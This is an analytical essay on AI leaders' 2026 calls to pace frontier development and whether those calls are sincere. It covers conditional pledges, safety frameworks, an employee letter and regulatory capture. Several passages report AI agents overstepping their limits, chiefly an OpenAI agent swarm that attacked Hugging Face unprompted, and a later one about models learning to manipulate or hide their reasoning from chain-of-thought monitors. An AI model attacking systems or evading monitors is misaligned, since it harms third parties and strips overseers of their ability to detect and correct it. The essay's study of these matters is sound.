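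On another panel, according to Transformer, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in. He replied, "I think so."

Neither man promised anything. Hassabis was talking about what he would advocate, and Google, which owns his laboratory, could overrule him. A single company or country could also prevent his condition from being met. He had already raised that condition in 2023, when he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He argued that the whole world would have to stop, including China, and that nobody could monitor it.

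Amodei set a narrower condition. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement with them. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out" (World Economic Forum transcript).

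In Schelling's terms, Amodei was saying that *k*, the smallest group that gains from restraint whatever outsiders do, could consist of Western developers alone, provided that China was short of chips. This claim is more useful than Hassabis's because it does not depend on Beijing's consent and American export rules are public. It is also rather vague. Amodei did not mention OpenAI, Meta or xAI, all of which would have to cooperate, or say how much the companies would slow down or for how long.

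Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, set out the company's position in June. It began with evidence that AI was speeding up the company's own work. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The company also gave each new model the same task of making a small AI training program run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In May 2025 Anthropic's model averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved about a 52-fold speedup. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

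Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people chose its direction, or AI might build its successors by itself. They considered a stall unlikely and worried that either of the other two would leave society too little time to prepare, so they wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They wrote that once systems existed for verifying a slowdown, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

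Anthropic's offer is more specific than anything said at Davos, but "we expect that we would" is a prediction, which a company can abandon with less embarrassment than a promise. Anthropic also wrote in the paper that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Yet Anthropic set a condition for joining a slowdown but did not say what danger would start one, what would end it, or who would decide whether the others had really slowed. One company cannot settle those points for everybody, but it could have published a draft for its rivals to criticise.

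The offer also depends on a way to verify that others have slowed down, and those who made it doubted that anyone could build one in time. They argued that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, because the chips and electricity have many other uses, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to develop, they added, and "we don't have that long." A conditional pledge commits a company to little when its condition is unlikely to be met. But Anthropic also promised to work on verification. It said its research institute would help build verification systems, bring policymakers and other companies together to discuss them, and publish the results. Anthropic can do these things without waiting for a rival, and outsiders can check whether it does.

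### Starting without China

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, separated what Anthropic would do immediately from what needed other companies or other governments. Amodei wrote that two developments had persuaded him that the industry had to slow down. The first was that AI's growing role in building new AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

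He had not supported a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies.
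2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do together, so it would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the promise to adopt evaluators is unconditional. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but mainly make a later slowdown verifiable. Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one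 of OpenAI's own tests.

For the third step, Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements. The Indian Express gives the examples of a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and mandatory testing of powerful models before release. A mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

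The same newspaper reports that Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down unilaterally if Chinese laboratories are free to keep advancing. Taken literally, that would rule out the second step, in which only the democracies slow down. But in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei wanted democracies to stay as far ahead of autocracies as they could, because a long lead would leave them room to slow down. This suggests a milder reading, that Western companies can slow down together without China as long as they stay ahead.

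According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Western developers took one or two years longer to reach a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would probably reach it first. The second step can therefore give Amodei the time he wants only if the American lead grows or China also slows down. This is why his plan also includes tighter chip export controls, action against smuggling, and protection against the theft and copying of American models.

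The Indian Express says he hoped that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. But he expected swarms capable of taking over the internet within a year, well before that period would end.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, shows more clearly how much restraint Anthropic will exercise alone and how much it wants everyone to share. The company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, a difference that Parekh (2026) also points out in *AI*. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept as law. An American law would not bind Chinese developers in China, so Amodei was willing to accept a much longer wait without them,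 as long as his American rivals had to accept it too.

### When a rival is less careful

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have safety policies that allow for the opposite case, in which competitors do not hold back.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. A clause added in April 2025 lets the company lower those requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability does less good if it is already freely available elsewhere. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the change to its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce publicly what it is doing, and remain more protective than the rival.

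These are real limits, and the duty to announce the change is a good one. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, and its promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready for them. In 2024 it added a footnote saying it could lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

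Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would turn policies like its own into common rules, but by 2026 the US government had shown little interest. In place of its old promise, the company offered to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

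Chris Painter, policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable but worrying. He told the magazine that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He also feared that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

Another difficulty with Anthropic's reasons is that competitors were already racing in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to pause if safeguards are inadequate is most useful when a company is under pressure to carry on without them, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment when that pressure had grown. Anthropic may have made the promise because it hoped for common rules, but it did not say that the promise depended on them.

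Under the February policy and the June paper taken together, Anthropic may pause if it is well ahead or if everyone near the frontier verifiably stops. Otherwise, it expects to keep going. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will usually meet neither condition. Its decision in November to put off training its next model went beyond what either document required, which counts in its favour.

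A company's promise to slow down if all its rivals do and its right to loosen safeguards if any rival is careless also have very different chances of taking effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has five rivals and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of behaving carefully. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 67 per cent that at least one does not. Because a single careless rival both cancels the promise and triggers the exemption, the exemption in this example is about twice as likely to take effect as the promise.

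### Slowing down without waiting

Some statements do not depend on what rivals do. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He has also said that companies should not wait for legislation, and told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally again.

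OpenAI's chief scientist had gone further a few days before Amodei's first essay appeared. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling here means training AI with more and more computing power, which he regards as the main source of progress. He believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements.

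Pachocki's reasons suggest what "as needed" might mean. OpenAI's main safety check is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing that text in training, because a model trained to write acceptable thoughts might hide the bad ones. But its tests showed that this check was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise in training. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki expected progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

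OpenAI could have set a public trigger by stating how much of a model's misbehaviour its monitors must catch and committing to stop scaling when they catch less. Pachocki gave no such figure, so OpenAI decides when withholding is needed, how long it lasts and whether to tell anyone.

His essay also shows how a developer can make an unconditional promise and still race. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubted that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. He wanted policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become mandatory minimum standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. If every developer had to meet the same standard, neither company would need the exemption it keeps in case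 rivals are careless.

### Which conditions an outsider could check

| Statement | Condition | Who decides | What the company would do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI, by default | Stop competing and assist the rival | Not stated |
| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | Every company and country joins | Not stated | Nothing promised; he would advocate a pause | Not stated |
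| Amodei at Davos, January 2026 | No American chip sales to China | Not stated | "Work out" the remaining competition with Hassabis | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Verification exists and others near the frontier slow down | Not stated | Slow down or pause | "Temporarily" |
| Amodei's second step, September 2026 | Companies in democracies agree, with government support | Companies and governments | Accept common limits on progress | Not stated |
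| Amodei's third step, September 2026 | Authoritarian governments agree and others can verify it | Governments | Accept limits agreed between states | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Possibly lower its own safeguards | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Significant risk and a significant lead | Anthropic | Consider a delay | Not stated |
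| Pachocki, September 2026 | "As needed" | OpenAI | Withhold further scaling | Not stated |

Outsiders could observe the conditions that depend on government action. Export rules, treaties and inspection systems are hard to keep secret, and a law that allowed competitors to agree on limits would be public. Outsiders could also tell if OpenAI used its exemption, provided the company kept its promise to announce it.

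The other conditions depend on information or judgements inside the companies. Public test scores give a rough idea of who is ahead, but a developer may have a stronger unreleased model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it privately expects a rival to reach AGI first, or whether its scientists have decided that scaling must stop. Embedded evaluators might be able to find out and tell the public, if their contracts allow it.

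By early December 2026 nobody had met the conditions for a joint slowdown. No international system existed to verify one, and the American and Chinese governments had not agreed to limit frontier training. In September Amodei was still asking for tighter chip controls, so he evidently did not think Washington had met the condition he set at Davos. At the end of November OpenAI still complained that it did not know whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. Companies that had completed Amodei's second step would know this.

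The condition in OpenAI's Charter is the only one that may already have been met, and OpenAI left it out of its newer principles. The only restraint so far, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, came from statements that did not require anyone else's agreement.

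## The case that the calls are sincere

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies acted on their own, which raises the question of why they need a government. People who believe the companies reply that a firm can sustain a short pause alone but not a long one.

### Asking someone stronger to take the option away

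A company that pauses for a few weeks loses some revenue and part of its lead. If it took the extra year or two that Amodei wants while rivals carried on, it would probably lose its place at the frontier, and many of its investors, customers and researchers would move to the new leader. A chief executive who wanted to go that slowly would have to keep refusing to speed up when most of the people he answers to wanted him to. He could promise in advance not to speed up, but his company could drop the promise, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment to pause.

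A government can take away a company's option to abandon restraint by passing a law that the company cannot waive and its rivals must also obey. Asking for such a law is a way for the company to commit itself, with the government enforcing the commitment.

Similarly, many British shopkeepers once wanted to close earlier in the evening, but voluntary agreements kept failing because any shop that stayed open took trade from the others. The Shop Hours Act of 1904 let a local council order all shops of one kind to close at a fixed hour if two-thirds of them agreed. Few people would call shopkeepers hypocrites for supporting such an order while staying open until it came.

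In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say the AI companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. At the G7 summit in June, according to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

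Competition law gives developers another reason to ask for oversight. If rivals agree to hold back a product, a court may treat them as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Even companies that trusted one another might therefore need a government's permission to slow down together, which is why Amodei's second step calls for government support.

The leaders are also asking for rules that would apply to their own products. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that they all wanted to target the few frontier models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than crack down broadly on AI. Their own companies make most of those models. A rule that exempts small developers would do little to hold back start-ups, although it could still hinder a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

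The hand-tying argument is convenient for the companies because it turns Anthropic's dropped promise, which looks like bad faith, into evidence that only an outside rule would hold. The argument therefore needs independent support.

### An old request, repeated after a refusal

The timing of the calls is some evidence that they are sincere. Amodei worked on AI risk as early as 2016, and he argued for regulation before a Senate committee in July 2023, two months after Altman and his colleagues proposed an authority like the IAEA. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, considers Amodei "mostly honest" partly because he called for safety rules long before he had any power to bring them about.

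OpenAI already had a financial interest in AI in May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old and Microsoft had just promised the company billions of dollars. Far more money was at stake by July 2026, when Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The early dates of the calls therefore count against the theory that the leaders invented the danger to promote a coming share sale. They don't show that the leaders would accept a strict rule now, when it would cost them far more than in 2023.

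The companies also kept asking after Washington had refused. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that on 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Amodei published his essay days later. President Trump rejected the idea, and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. By the end of the month, Altman and Amodei had taken their case to the UN Security Council.

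Once officials have refused a rule, a company that doesn't want it can repeat the request with less risk of getting it. But the administration had shown over the summer that it could hold back the companies' models, so publicly contradicting officials is a risk. The repeated calls are therefore mild evidence of sincerity.

### The employees' letter

Better evidence comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison.

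The employees who signed wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical and governance tools to slow all frontier development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

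The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than pause. The letter does not define the tools for doing so. One signatory, Lauren Deason of Meta, said that "much more clarity will be needed" about what the ability to pace AI means.

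The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, as well as Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 proposal who has since left to found his own company. Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading names.

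*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that about one employee in ten had signed at Anthropic, one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind; Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

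Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", though six weeks later Pachocki warned that no laboratory could responsibly scale at full speed for much longer. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI's part in the drafting shows that it made some effort, but may also help explain why the letter requires nothing of the company.

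Signing required little sacrifice, since the employers approved and nobody had to stop work. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected repercussions. The wide disagreement among the 70 people who left comments is more revealing. Their comments would probably be more alike if the call for pacing were only a line agreed by executives. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced.

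People outside the safety teams also signed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down. OpenAI has since reported the same trend, with its research organisation using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour in mid-August, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

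The letter may also make a joint slowdown a little more likely. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. His argument holds if each company prefers to slow down when its rivals do, because then doubt about the rivals is what stops it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed for a similar reason. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

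The signatories could be the kind of domestic faction that Putnam says foreign pressure needs in order to work. Some of the companies' sharpest critics took the letter seriously. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong agreement among rivals was a warning people should heed. Wildeford said it looked almost like "a call for help". Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, became more hopeful that the world would manage AI's acceleration well.

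Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger by presenting the possible end of civilisation as an "emerging risk". thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let people who disagreed about how bad things were sign the same letter. That made it a better petition, but the number of signatures therefore cannot show how much restraint the signatories would accept.

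One signatory, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic on 8 September, saying of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, disagreed with Coxon about whether a decent person should help build AI. But he agreed in public that it could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

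### Why build it at all?

Amodei answers that others will build AI whatever Anthropic does. If careful people refuse to build it, he argues, the world either goes without the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian states. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and release their models. A company at the frontier can therefore make AI safer by showing that careful development is commercially possible and pressing its competitors to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top".

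When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, for example, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such refusals. He also says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

There is some evidence that AI developers adopt safety measures when their competitors do. In September, soon after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman did the same. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. But Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, as *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out. By then Meta had promised at a government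 summit in Seoul to publish one, and it did so days before the deadline, so competition doesn't fully explain why developers published these frameworks.

Competition is best at correcting faults that customers notice. If a model lies to its users, they complain and the company hurries to fix it. They are much less likely to notice that a company is using an untested model to build the next one. The most demanding practice in Anthropic's policy was its promise to pause, which did not spread through the industry, and Anthropic gave it up when its rivals kept racing. The race to the top seems to spread practices that barely reduce a company's lead. Slowing down reduces that lead much more, which would explain why Amodei, if he is sincere, now wants a law as well.

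The claim that others would build AI anyway is weaker than it sounds. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If he is right, each of the two is the other's main reason to hurry, even though each says the race would go on without it. Others would probably build the technology eventually, but they might take longer.

Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". One reason, according to an article in Lawfare, is that competitors copy and reverse-engineer new AI systems so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up instead of leaving them behind. The openness that spreads Anthropic's safety methods therefore also helps spread capabilities.

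Whether a careful developer does more good than harm by leading depends on how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk. Suppose the leader's example lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, and each extra year of preparation lowers it by 4. Leading is then worthwhile as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 15 months. If each extra year lowers the chance by 10 points, the limit falls to six months. These figures are invented, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, which implies a low limit.

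His view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment gives him a partial defence. If so, speeding up the field in those years prevented little useful safety research, although it left governments less time to write laws. But he says models are now worth studying, so the defence no longer applies. His reasoning supports founding Anthropic better than it supports staying in front in 2026. He admits that the trade-offs have become "more acute", and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

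Pachocki gives a different reason for carrying on. The best argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument isn't entirely circular, because a hospital attacked by one AI system may well need another to protect it. But if every developer reasons this way, each one's defensive model gives the others a reason to build a stronger one.

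### What a sincere company would do

If the calls are sincere, we would expect the companies to make sacrifices before any treaty exists, and larger ones as their warnings grow more urgent. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead. An outsider can test such a claim by checking what the company gave up and whether a rival gained from it.

Sincere companies should also lobby for the treaty and for the domestic laws it would need. In particular, they should press Congress to let competitors agree on safety limits. Asking would take little effort, and the permission would make a joint slowdown easier. Since companies could abuse that permission to fix prices, they should welcome a regulator at their discussions.

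If the calls are sincere, developers should also accept outside checks before anyone forces them to. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is stronger evidence of sincerity if the evaluators can publish bad news without the company's consent and keep their access afterwards. A company would seriously weaken the case for its sincerity if it shut out its evaluators after a critical report, or paid lobbyists to defeat a bill containing what its chief executive had asked for.

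## The case that the calls put restraint off

A chief executive can believe all his own warnings about AI and still benefit from calling for oversight that is unlikely to come soon. People who distrust these calls disagree about what is wrong with them. Campaigners for AI safety think the companies are asking for too little, while some investors and the Chinese state press think they are making large demands that would fall mostly on others.

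### Waiting for Washington and Beijing

A joint slowdown would need the American government's consent and, in most versions, the Chinese government's too. While the companies wait, they can keep building and tell anyone who objects that they have offered to stop. This argument applies even if the companies are sincere, because an executive who wants a treaty may train the same models in the meantime as one who is glad there isn't one.

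A company can put off much of its own restraint by calling for oversight. Anthropic, for example, waits before letting a new model help build the next one, and Amodei has asked Congress to require a wait more than four times as long. He evidently thinks the longer wait is worth having, but most of it will not happen until there is a law.

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in the Trump White House, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he added that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business. If he is right, a company could slow down a little without losing customers, but that doesn't show that it could survive the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

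The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, thinks governments should act without waiting for a treaty. The day after Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but said the situation needed "practical solutions". He wanted every country to do the following immediately:

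- license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, with the company guaranteeing that they are safe and controllable
- make AI companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if it is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- shut companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of its market

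A national legislature could pass any of the measures on Aguirre's list. A country with no frontier developers could still keep an unsafe American model off its market, and no country needs China's agreement to prosecute a negligent executive. The list therefore undermines the idea that restraint has to start with a treaty, although it doesn't remove the domestic-foreign trap.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty that would prohibit superintelligence altogether, which none of the company proposals would do. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he said the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international agreement. He thinks such a ban would be enforceable now, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make. He warns that within a few years, better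 algorithms and hardware could let someone build superintelligence with so few resources that no one would notice.

If Miotti is right, waiting makes the eventual treaty harder to enforce. A developer that finds cheaper ways to train models while it waits would also make its own condition for restraint harder to meet.

The companies can answer that they have already shown some restraint. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Support for an agreement with China also comes from outside the industry, including from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that trains no models and so has no restraint of its own to put off. In September, its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their AI talks that month.

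These answers refute the claim that the companies will do nothing until others act. They do less to refute the charge that the calls delay restraint, because the companies have so far shown only weeks of it, and Amodei says the danger requires a year or more.

### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture is usually associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. The established airlines had to obey the board, which also protected them from new competitors.

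Safety rules for AI could have a similar effect if they cost every developer about the same amount. Suppose testing, audits and reports cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. Liu Dian of Fudan University makes this argument in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which also cites Stigler. He expects such rules to slow the leaders' competitors more than the leaders.

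Anthropic's proposals for American law partly meet this objection. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Even then, the rules would apply only to a developer whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Universities and most start-ups would be exempt. Covered companies would have to hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing a lenient one.

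The exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but a developer with little revenue and a modest research budget could train a dangerous model and give it away without being covered by the rules. Anthropic wants lawmakers to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what models can do.

The framework would also let a government agency block a model or have it withdrawn. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that has released an open model can't, because people already have copies. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor, accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to a BBC report quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But since nobody can undo an open release, there is a good safety reason to check open models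 more strictly beforehand, even if it would also help Anthropic's business.

A coordinated slowdown could also preserve the leaders' advantage, depending on its design. Suppose the leader scores 60 on some measure of capability, a follower scores 50, and each gains 20 points a year, which puts the follower six months behind. If a rule limits every company to 10 points a year, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present score, so the leader's head start doubles. If the rule instead bars every company from passing 70 until safeguards are ready, the leader reaches 70 in six months and has to stop, and the follower catches up six months later.

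The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would work like the ceiling of 70 once someone set their levels. Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could apply to every developer's speed or only to the most capable models, so a critic who suspects the leaders of protecting their position should ask which kind of limit is proposed.

Amodei gave such critics a useful quotation when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Slowing down together is attractive precisely because nobody falls behind, and he would have had to say something similar to persuade a rival, so the sentence need not be an admission that he wants to keep his place at the top, though it can sound like one. It does show that he wasn't offering to give up any of Anthropic's position as part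 of a joint slowdown.

Governments could still use the companies' knowledge without accepting their terms. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, SiliconANGLE reported in July. Enforceability would address the problem of delay, because a company could no longer earn credit for a promise it was free to ignore, but it wouldn't prevent regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board's rules kept competitors out because they were enforceable. Governments would also need to decide who writes the standards and who pays the people who test for compliance.

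### A share sale

Anthropic filed draft paperwork for a stock-market listing in early June. By September, it hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times. Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible listing.

Critics give two ways a call to slow down might help sell shares. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs a robotics programme in Shenzhen, said that warnings about the fate of civilisation make an AI company look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation (People's Daily). Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the company could pass off weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

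The timing of Amodei's essay is weak evidence. The essay also came four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and less than three weeks after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack. Amodei had asked for regulation years before there were any shares to sell. Calling for limits on your own product is also an odd way to attract investors, because it invites regulation, and a buyer who believed the call would expect slower growth.

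Anthropic's prospectus will be a better test than the date of the essay. In the United States, investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in its share offering documents, and the law that shields many predictions by listed companies does not cover initial offerings. If Anthropic told investors in its prospectus exactly when it would slow down and what that might cost them, it would be easier to sue if it never meant to slow down. As with Schelling's borrower, the risk of a lawsuit would make its promise more believable.

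Anthropic's contracts for computing power are stronger evidence for the critics. Global Times lists a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale, more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years, and payments to SpaceX of about $15 billion a year. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet these commitments, which makes a long slowdown more expensive.

Yet those chips can also be used to run existing models for customers or for safety research, so we can't tell from the contracts how much Anthropic will spend on training more powerful models. Global Times also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work when Amodei called on others to do so. That was a fair criticism in September, before Anthropic put off training its next model in November.

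### "Cold War playbook"

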